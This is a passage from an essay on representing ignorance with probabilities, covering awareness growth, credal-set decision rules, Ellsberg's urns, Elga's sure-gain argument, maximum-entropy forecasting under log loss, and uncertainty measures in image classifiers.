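A person who reserved probability for a catch-all outcome can take the newcomer's share from it. If Peter has 0.5, Paul 0.3 and "someone else" 0.2, a detective who hears of Quinn might give her 0.15 and leave 0.05 in reserve, without changing Peter's or Paul's share. Evidence that arrives before the detective has thought of Quinn is harder to handle. To update on a footprint, the detective must know how probable such a footprint is if the killer is someone else, and there is little basis for estimating that about an unknown person. Suppose the footprint has a probability of 0.1 for Peter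 and for Paul. If the figure for "someone else" is 0.01, the catch-all drops from 0.2 to 0.02, and if it is 0.5, the catch-all rises to 0.56.

Another proposal, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old outcomes. If Peter had 0.625 and Paul 0.375 and Quinn receives 0.2, Peter drops to 0.5 and Paul to 0.3. Ruling Quinn out would restore the old probabilities, which explains the name. The rule doesn't determine how much Quinn should get.

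The old ratios also aren't always worth keeping. Suppose the main evidence against Paul is that a camera recorded his car near the scene, and the detective then learns that Paul has a sister who drives it. The probability assigned to her should come mostly from Paul's share, not Peter's. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, start from the Bayesian maxim of leaving alone any belief that the new experience doesn't directly affect. According to a notice from Stockholm University, they conclude that the ratio rule isn't appropriate in general and that a more restricted principle should replace it. Roussos, discussing counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, proposes dividing the process into two stages. A person first works out how their view of the possibilities has changed, then extends their probabilities to the new ones.

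One can also apply maximum entropy again to the longer list, keeping whatever constraints still hold. Suppose the detective discovers that Big Boss employs a third man, Pat. The coin toss still fixes Mary's probability at 0.5, so the three men get 1/6 each. The ratio rule fails here because giving Pat any probability would lower Mary's below 0.5.

If the newcomer is instead an outsider with a grudge, the coin toss has no bearing on him. It shows only that Mary is as likely as Peter and Paul together. Maximum entropy under that constraint keeps the old ratios among the original suspects, so the two methods agree about them. But it also gives the outsider a probability of 0.26, which is large when there is no evidence against him.

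| Case | Peter | Paul | Mary | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | none |
| Pat, maximum entropy | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Pat, old ratios kept and the same share for Pat | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| Outsider, maximum entropy | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.369 | 0.261 |

The advantage of starting afresh is that the order of discovery doesn't matter. Someone who learns of Pat late assigns the same probabilities as if Pat had been on the list from the start, provided they remember their constraints. But Pat's probability of 1/6 still depends on the length of the list. With ten more men on it, each man's probability would be 0.038.

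### Two experiments on awareness

Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn (2024), in *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth*, compared the last proposal with what people do. In one of their four stories, overnight rain is unlikely but almost always leaves the lawn wet, and in the morning the lawn is wet. A neighbour also has a sprinkler, which rarely turns on by accident but often wets the lawn when it does. The other three stories have the same structure, with low magnesium, a slow car start or agitated dogs in place of the wet lawn.

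The researchers calculated the maximum-entropy answers using illustrative numbers. If rain has a probability of 0.15, and the lawn is wet with probability 0.99 after rain and 0.05 otherwise, seeing a wet lawn raises the probability of rain to 0.78. Learning that a sprinkler exists leaves this probability unchanged, because the constraints already fix how often the lawn is wet. Learning that the sprinkler ran lowers it from 0.78 to 0.19. The order in which people hear about the two causes should make no difference.

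In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 237 participants to three groups. One group heard about both causes at the start. Another heard about the sprinkler only after judging how likely rain was, given the wet lawn. The third followed the same sequence but also judged the likelihood of rain after learning that the sprinkler existed and before learning whether it had run. Participants received the probabilities in words, such as "unlikely", and answered on a slider from 0 to 100 per cent. In the second experiment, 288 people followed the same design and also judged how likely each cause was to produce the effect.

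In both experiments, estimates for rain rose when the lawn was wet and fell again when the sprinkler had run, as the theory predicts. The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.25), and Fuchs and colleagues conclude that the responses were largely consistent with maximum entropy. This is weak support, because a failure to find a difference doesn't show that there was none, and any method that gives the same answer in either order would pass the test. The model statistics printed for the second experiment also look like a copying error, since they are almost identical to those for the first, down to the degrees of freedom, although the second experiment had 51 more participants.

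One result against the theory is that participants lowered their estimates for rain just from learning that the sprinkler existed. The drop was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.16) but was in the second (p = 0.003). Participants weren't told how often the lawn is wet without rain, so maximum entropy does allow a change, but only of about 0.001.

The experiments also tested an easier kind of discovery than the detective's. Fuchs and colleagues distinguish refinement, which adds a new question (such as whether the sprinkler ran), from expansion, which adds a new answer to an old question. They studied refinement, where rain and no rain can keep their old probabilities. The detective's fourth suspect is an expansion, so any probability given to that suspect must come from those already on the list.

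## Does a separate measure of ignorance lead to better decisions?

The detective can leave probability undivided between Peter and Paul, but may have time to search only one of their houses tonight. By choosing Paul's, the detective seems to treat him as at least as likely to be guilty as Peter. Some Bayesians conclude that a separate measure of ignorance can't matter, because everyone has to act, actions amount to bets, and bets imply probabilities. On this view, even a person who says "I don't know" has a probability.

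### Choices as bets

The wiki of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, summarizes the argument as "refusing to choose is itself a choice". *Knightian uncertainty*, a post on the same forum named after the economist Frank Knight's idea of unmeasurable uncertainty, adds that the bets in question arise whenever someone must make a decision, not from con artists, and that doing nothing is one of the options.

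A forum thread called *Unknown unknowns* applies this to cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Its first poster had met people who declined to sign up because, they said, no belief about its chances of working could be justified. The thread argues that these people still have to decide whether to sign up, and having no belief doesn't help them do so. It also argues that, as evidence accumulated, they would at some point have to jump from no belief to a definite one, which makes it unclear what effect the earlier evidence had.

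One commenter replied that there is no jump, because "I don't know" is the maximum-entropy distribution, which is 50/50 for any yes-or-no question, and added that cryonics looks great at those odds. The person who started the thread doubted that people who say "I don't know" mean anything like this, and that doubt seems right. The maximum-entropy rule's answers also depend on how the question is divided, as with Keynes's three countries.

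Another commenter suggested answering with two prices. They would buy a bet on a fair coin at 49 per cent and sell at 51. For a bet that someone now frozen will be revived, they would buy at 0.0001 per cent and sell at 85. The gap reflects how little they know, and it can shrink gradually as evidence comes in, which avoids the jump. But the gap doesn't measure ignorance alone, because it also widens when they suspect the other bettor knows more. If a friend tosses a fair coin, looks at it and then offers a bet, heads still has probability 1/2 until the offer comes, but nobody should promise in advance to take either side.

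To get a single probability, the betting argument also has to assume a price at which the detective would either buy or sell a ticket that pays out if Paul is guilty. Whether the detective must have such a price is the point in dispute. Searching Paul's house reveals at most an inequality between two probabilities, and not even that if Paul lives nearer. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a forum essay defending sets of probabilities, grants that a person might name one number if forced to. That makes the number better than the other numbers, but not better than declining to give one. Where the probabilities don't settle a choice, the essay recommends deciding on other grounds, such as moral duties.

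Representing ignorance as a range of probabilities can change what someone chooses. Suppose we know only that the killer was a man, either Peter or Paul. One ticket pays $100 if it was Peter, and another pays $100 if it was Paul. Someone who gives each man a probability of exactly 1/2 is indifferent between the tickets, so an extra dollar with Peter's ticket would make them choose it. Someone whose probability for Peter ranges from 0 to 1 needn't prefer Peter's ticket even with the extra dollar, because at a probability of 0.4 Peter's ticket plus the dollar is worth $41 and Paul's ticket is worth $60. The two people can therefore act differently, but it doesn't follow that the second acts better.

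### What one coin can buy

The clearest cases where a single probability isn't enough come from within Bayesian theory. In *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability*, Chapman imagines a player with a hundred one-dollar coins and some gambling boxes. Each coin put into a box returns either $2 or nothing. The brown box pays out 45 per cent of the time. Two green boxes look identical, but one pays out 90 per cent of the time and the other never does. The player has drawn one of them at random. A blue box has a fixed payout rate, chosen at random from the whole percentages between 0 and 90.

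On the first coin, each of the three colours pays out with probability 0.45, so playing one coin loses ten cents on average. A player with only one coin should keep it, but a player with a hundred can try one and stake the other 99 only if the first pays out.

| Box | Chance that the first coin pays | Chance after one payout | Chance after one failure | Average gain from trying one coin, then staking 99 if it pays |
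|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −$4.6 |
| Blue | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.32 | $9.1 |
| Green | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.08 | $35.5 |

For the green box the player can do a little better. After one failure, the chance of holding the good box is 1 in 11, but with $98 left to win, a second coin gains $5.58 on average. After two failures the chance is 1 in 101, and the player should stop. This plan gains $38.61 on average.

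Chapman concludes that a single probability doesn't capture what the player knows. A commenter, Jeremy Salwen, objected that ordinary expected value handles the problem when applied to whole strategies instead of single coins. With two coins and a green box, keeping both leaves $2, playing both leaves an average of $1.80, and playing the second only if the first pays leaves an average of $2.26. Salwen is right that no new decision rule is needed, but Chapman is also right, because the calculation uses the probabilities of the two kinds of box, which the single figure of 0.45 doesn't contain.

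The mutual information between the next payout and the kind of box does distinguish the boxes, at 0.76 bits for green and zero for brown. But it doesn't measure the value of a trial, which depends on the payoffs and the remaining choices. A box that is equally likely to never pay or to pay 45 per cent of the time has a mutual information of 0.27 bits, yet nobody should put a coin in it, because even the better kind loses money. A player with a green box and only one coin can't use the 0.76 bits, because there is no later choice for the information to improve.

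All of this requires probabilities for the kinds of box. A sequel, *Probability and radical uncertainty*, describes a black box covered in runes, about which the player knows nothing. A player who assumed a flat distribution over its payout rate would play it much as they would the blue box, though only the blue box's distribution comes from a random device.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg considered which of Keynes's two urns people would rather bet on, one with equal numbers of black and red balls or one with an unknown mix. The bet pays $100 for drawing a named colour. Many people prefer the known urn whichever colour is named, and *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) reports that later experiments found the same preference.

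No single distribution fits those preferences. Preferring the known urn when betting on black implies that black has a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, and preferring it when betting on red implies the same for red. The two probabilities would then add up to less than 1.

A credal set can accommodate them, given a rule for choosing with it. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the main candidates:

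- Γ-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected value over the set is highest.
- Γ-maximax picks the option whose highest expected value is highest.
- Maximality rejects an option only if some other option beats it under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set.

Γ-maximin produces Ellsberg's pattern. The expected value of a bet on the unknown urn could be anything from $0 to $100, so its worst case is $0, compared with $50 for the known urn.

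The rules give different answers when the detective knows only that the killer was a man and can choose Peter's ticket, Paul's ticket or $45 in cash. Γ-maximin selects the cash, and Γ-maximax selects either ticket. Maximality permits all three, since neither ticket beats $45 under every distribution. E-admissibility excludes the cash, because whatever Peter's probability is, one of the tickets is worth at least $50. If the detective may also toss a fair coin to choose a ticket, that gamble is worth $50 under every distribution, so maximality excludes the cash and Γ-maximin selects the toss.

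*Knightian uncertainty* argues against Γ-maximin, mainly because the rule is less cautious than it seems. In one example, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open a drawer. Drawer B pays $2 or $10, depending on the box. Drawer A, in the worse box, loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred, but a large prize gives it a slightly higher expected value than B. Γ-maximin considers only the worse box and opens A. The rule assumes the worst about which box the player faces, but it treats the odds inside that box by expected value, as a Bayesian would. According to the post, a player can avoid ruinous bets by counting large losses as more than proportionally bad, which ordinary expected utility already allows.

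The same post describes a tennis match, already played, between a very strong player and a very weak one. A bettor who doesn't know which is which, and gives each player's victory a probability range from 0 to 1, would refuse odds of a billion to one on either. The bettor would accept if a coin toss chose the player, but only by applying the rule to the toss and the bet together.

### Turning down a sure gain

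*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives the best-known argument against sets of probabilities. In its example, a person knows that they will receive two offers, one right after the other, about a statement H, such as "it will rain tomorrow".

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Accepting both bets brings in $5 for certain. If someone's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Many decision rules for credal sets allow this person to refuse A and then B, and so gain nothing. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person who cares only about money would do that.

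The objection is that these rules let people forgo a sure gain. Maximality, used one step at a time, can also let them incur a sure loss. It permits a detective who holds Peter's ticket and a dollar to swap both for Paul's ticket, since neither side of the trade is better under every distribution. It then permits the detective to swap Paul's ticket for Peter's, which leaves the detective with the original ticket but without the dollar.

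Elga considers several repairs. People could bet according to the middle of their range, here 0.45, but then evidence too thin to settle a probability would still set the price of a $100 ticket at exactly $45. They could narrow their range when they act, so that refusing A leaves them with 0.6 to 0.8 and willing to take B, but by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make a person more confident of rain. Or they could refuse A while planning to take B. Against this, Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused A, taking or refusing B has exactly the same consequences as if nobody had ever offered her A, so refusing B can't be rational in one case and irrational in the other.

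The strength of this argument depends on how people look ahead. Under Γ-maximin, someone who considers each bet alone refuses both. Someone who works backwards takes both, because they see that after taking A, adding B turns a possible loss into a certain $5, whereas after refusing A they would refuse B too and get nothing. Maximality is harder to defend, because B stays optional whatever happened to A. Applying maximality to whole plans instead of single steps excludes both the double refusal and the swaps, and *Should you go with your best guess?* likewise holds that people with indeterminate beliefs can avoid dominated strategies. On that approach, Sally's case becomes an objection to caring about plans at all.

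Elga says he has no further argument for the premise that refusing both bets is irrational, and Isaac Levi accepted that his own theory permits refusing both. Chandler replies that Elga has not justified so strong a principle, and that at least one version of the imprecise model, though not every version, satisfies a slightly weaker one. Elga's argument seems to show that a credal set needs a rule for sequences of choices as well as for single ones, but it does not rule out credal sets.

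Maximality is also criticized for ruling out too few options. *Should you go with your best guess?* discusses Andreas Mogensen's argument that the rule can't rank a charity that distributes bednets above one that grants wishes to sick children once we count all the distant effects of population growth. The essay attributes this problem to trying to weigh every distant consequence. The rule is decisive enough for ordinary goals, since no sensible probability distribution makes walking into the road without looking safer than using the pavement.

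### Paying not to know

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for a Bayesian who maximizes expected utility, getting free evidence before a decision never lowers its expected value. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that this theorem doesn't hold for imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision rules.

Ellsberg's unknown urn supplies an example. A fair coin will determine whether a $100 bet on the urn backs black or red, and the alternative is $40 in cash. Before the toss, the bet wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50 and Γ-maximin takes it. Once the player has seen the coin, the bet is on a definite colour, its worst case is $0, and Γ-maximin takes the $40. The same happens whichever way the coin lands. A player who foresees this would pay up to $10 to choose without looking. (This is dilation again, now with a price.)

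Under maximality, someone who has seen the coin may take either the bet or the cash, so looking needn't leave them worse off. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* favours theories like this, which only permit people to avoid free evidence, over theories that require them to. Even permitting it is a concession, because a Bayesian never has reason to avoid free evidence. If a Γ-maximin player chooses a plan before the toss and keeps to it, looking won't leave them worse off, but they have to disregard the rule afterwards.

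### Masses for belief, probabilities for bets

Smets proposed that people should hold and update their beliefs as masses, and use the pignistic transform to convert them to probabilities only when they have to bet. The betting argument then loses its force, because people can bet with probabilities without holding their beliefs as probabilities.

The proposal changes decisions because converting masses to probabilities before updating can give a different result from converting them afterwards. Before Peter's alibi, the detective bets according to the even split either way. After the alibi, suppose a ticket pays $100 if Mary is guilty. A detective who conditioned the even split values it at $66.67, and one who updated the masses values it at $50.

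The second detective can be made to lose money for certain if everyone knows that the question of Peter's guilt is about to be settled. Beforehand, this detective would pay $66.67 for the ticket on Mary, refundable if Peter is guilty, and would accept $4.17 for a promise to pay $16.67 if he is. If Peter is cleared, the detective then sells the ticket on Mary for $50. The detective loses $12.50 whether Peter is guilty or not. A defender could say that nobody should quote prices on an announcement without planning for it, and users of credal sets could give the same reply. The prices are harder to defend, since $50 is the least that the ticket on Mary could be worth after the alibi.

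*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) takes a similar approach with neural networks, which assign belief to sets of labels and make predictions from pignistic probabilities. In tests of six kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, entropy closely tracked a model's confidence in its answer, while nonspecificity hardly did. Nonspecificity therefore contains information that the confidence score lacks, but this doesn't show that using it leads to better decisions.

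### Maximum entropy as a guard

There is a defence of maximum entropy that treats it purely as a decision. The Danish mathematician Flemming Topsøe gave it in 1979, and Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid extended it in 2004. A forecaster must announce a distribution q. If outcome i occurs, the forecaster loses log2(1/q_i) bits, so a confident mistake is expensive. This is logarithmic loss, and it also describes the length of messages in a code designed for q. If the true distribution is p, the expected loss is

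sum of p × log2(1/q) = (Shannon entropy of p) + (relative entropy of p with respect to q).

The forecaster knows only that p belongs to a credal set. Suppose the set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and let p* be the member with the highest entropy. By the minimax theorem, announcing p* minimizes the worst-case expected loss, which then equals the entropy of p*.

To prove this, first suppose that p* is the true distribution. Every announcement then has an expected loss of at least the entropy of p*, because relative entropy is never negative, so nobody can guarantee a smaller loss. Next suppose that announcing p* gave a larger expected loss than this under some other member p of the set. Moving slightly from p* towards p would then raise the entropy, since its initial rate of change equals the difference between the two losses. But p* has the highest entropy in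 the set, so there is no such p.

For the die with a mean of 5, announcing the maximum-entropy probabilities gives an average loss of 1.97 bits per roll under every distribution with that mean, even if the die always lands on 5. Announcing 1/3 each for 4, 5 and 6 would give an average loss of only 1.58 bits if the die landed only on those faces, but an infinite average loss if it had any chance of landing on 1. The theorem also lets us interpret upper entropy as the smallest average loss that anyone can guarantee.

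Choosing the maximum-entropy distribution from a set may not minimize the worst-case loss if the set isn't convex. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9, and mixtures of the two are excluded. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.47 bits, but announcing the wrong one gives an expected log loss of 3 bits. Announcing 1/2 minimizes the worst-case expected loss, but 1/2 isn't in the set.

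The guard isn't a belief. The forecaster who announces 0.478 for a 6 hasn't learned that the die lands on 6 nearly half the time, and would announce something else if the penalty were different. Three penalties give three answers for the same die:

| Penalty | Best guard for faces 1 to 6 | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.021, 0.039, 0.072, 0.136, 0.255, 0.478 | 1.97 bits |
| Squared error, summed over the faces | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.70 |
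| 1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right one | guess 4, 5 or 6 with chances 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 | 0.67 |

When the penalty is squared error, the forecast that best guards against the worst case is the one that maximizes the Rényi entropy of order 2. That distribution looked absurd as an account of what to believe, but it is a sensible guard because squared error never heavily penalizes giving zero probability to an outcome that occurs. The maximum-entropy probabilities have a worst-case penalty of 0.81 under squared error. For right-or-wrong guesses, the best guard no longer matches the least predictable distribution in the set, which is 1/3 each for 4, 5 and 6. What the evidence supports can't depend on how someone will score the forecast, so these distributions can't all describe it, and nothing singles out the one for logarithmic scoring.

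Treating the guard as a belief also goes wrong when new evidence arrives. In the assassin example, the guard splits the probability of a male assassin evenly between Peter and Paul. After Peter's alibi, Mary's probability is between 1/2 and 1. Conditioning the old guard gives Mary 2/3, which has an expected loss of 1.085 bits if Big Boss always sends Paul. The guard against the new range gives Mary and Paul 1/2 each, and its expected loss is 1 bit wherever Mary's probability falls in that range. The forecaster therefore has to compute a new guard from the credal set.

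### Six measures in image classifiers

Machine learning allows a more direct test, since a classifier can decline to answer and researchers can check whether it declined on the right images. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare second-order distributions with credal sets. Earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of the representation from the quality of the underlying model, so this one built both representations from the same predictions, made by four to ten versions or runs of a network on each image.

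The distribution gives every prediction equal weight. The credal set gives each label a range from the lowest to the highest probability that any prediction gave it. If four networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.2, the range is 0.2 to 0.9. If three networks give 0.9 and two give 0.2, the range is the same, but the mutual information rises from 0.28 to 0.39 bits, because only the distribution reflects how many networks gave each probability.

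Wang and colleagues computed three measures of ignorance from each representation, for six model families with ten training runs each, on 14 benchmarks. In selective prediction, the classifier abstains on the images with the highest ignorance, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over different abstention rates. The other task is to spot images unlike those in training, and the score is the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher ignorance value than a familiar one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives average scores for three benchmarks.

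| Measure | Representation | Abstaining, CIFAR-10 | Spotting house numbers after training on CIFAR-10 | Spotting corrupted photographs of ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | distribution | 0.9807 | 0.766 | 0.825 |
| Variance, label by label | distribution | 0.9815 | 0.769 | 0.830 |
| Distance from a central prediction | distribution | 0.9823 | 0.817 | 0.851 |
| Extended nonspecificity | set | 0.9822 | 0.830 | 0.856 |
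| Upper minus lower entropy | set | 0.9764 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Widest range for any event | set | 0.9819 | 0.804 | 0.846 |

Neither representation does best on every task. For deciding when to abstain, the distance measure does best in the statistical comparisons, but the averages differ only in the third decimal place, partly because the classifiers were already accurate and the measures reject many of the same images. The differences are larger for detecting unfamiliar images. Extended nonspecificity had the highest average on all four main benchmarks, and on the two in the table it significantly outperformed each of the other five measures in all six model families. The popular entropy gap often came last. Wang and colleagues suggest that it depends only on the width of the entropy range, so sets of very different shapes can score the same.

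This is good evidence that the choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of representation. On the house numbers, mutual information and the distance measure differ by 0.051 although they use the same distribution, while the best measures for the two representations differ by only 0.013. The comparison is weaker evidence for having a separate measure of ignorance at all. The six measures don't include the entropy of the averaged prediction or its top probability, so the comparison can't show how much a separate measure improves on abstaining whenever the classifier's ordinary probabilities are close together.

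The tasks are also indirect tests, because ignorance has no observable true value to check the measures against. Neither task sets a penalty for a wrong answer or an abstention, and Chapman's boxes show how much the value of abstaining depends on such penalties. Every measure here depends on disagreement between predictions, so if all the networks give an unfamiliar image the same confident label, all six measures are close to zero.
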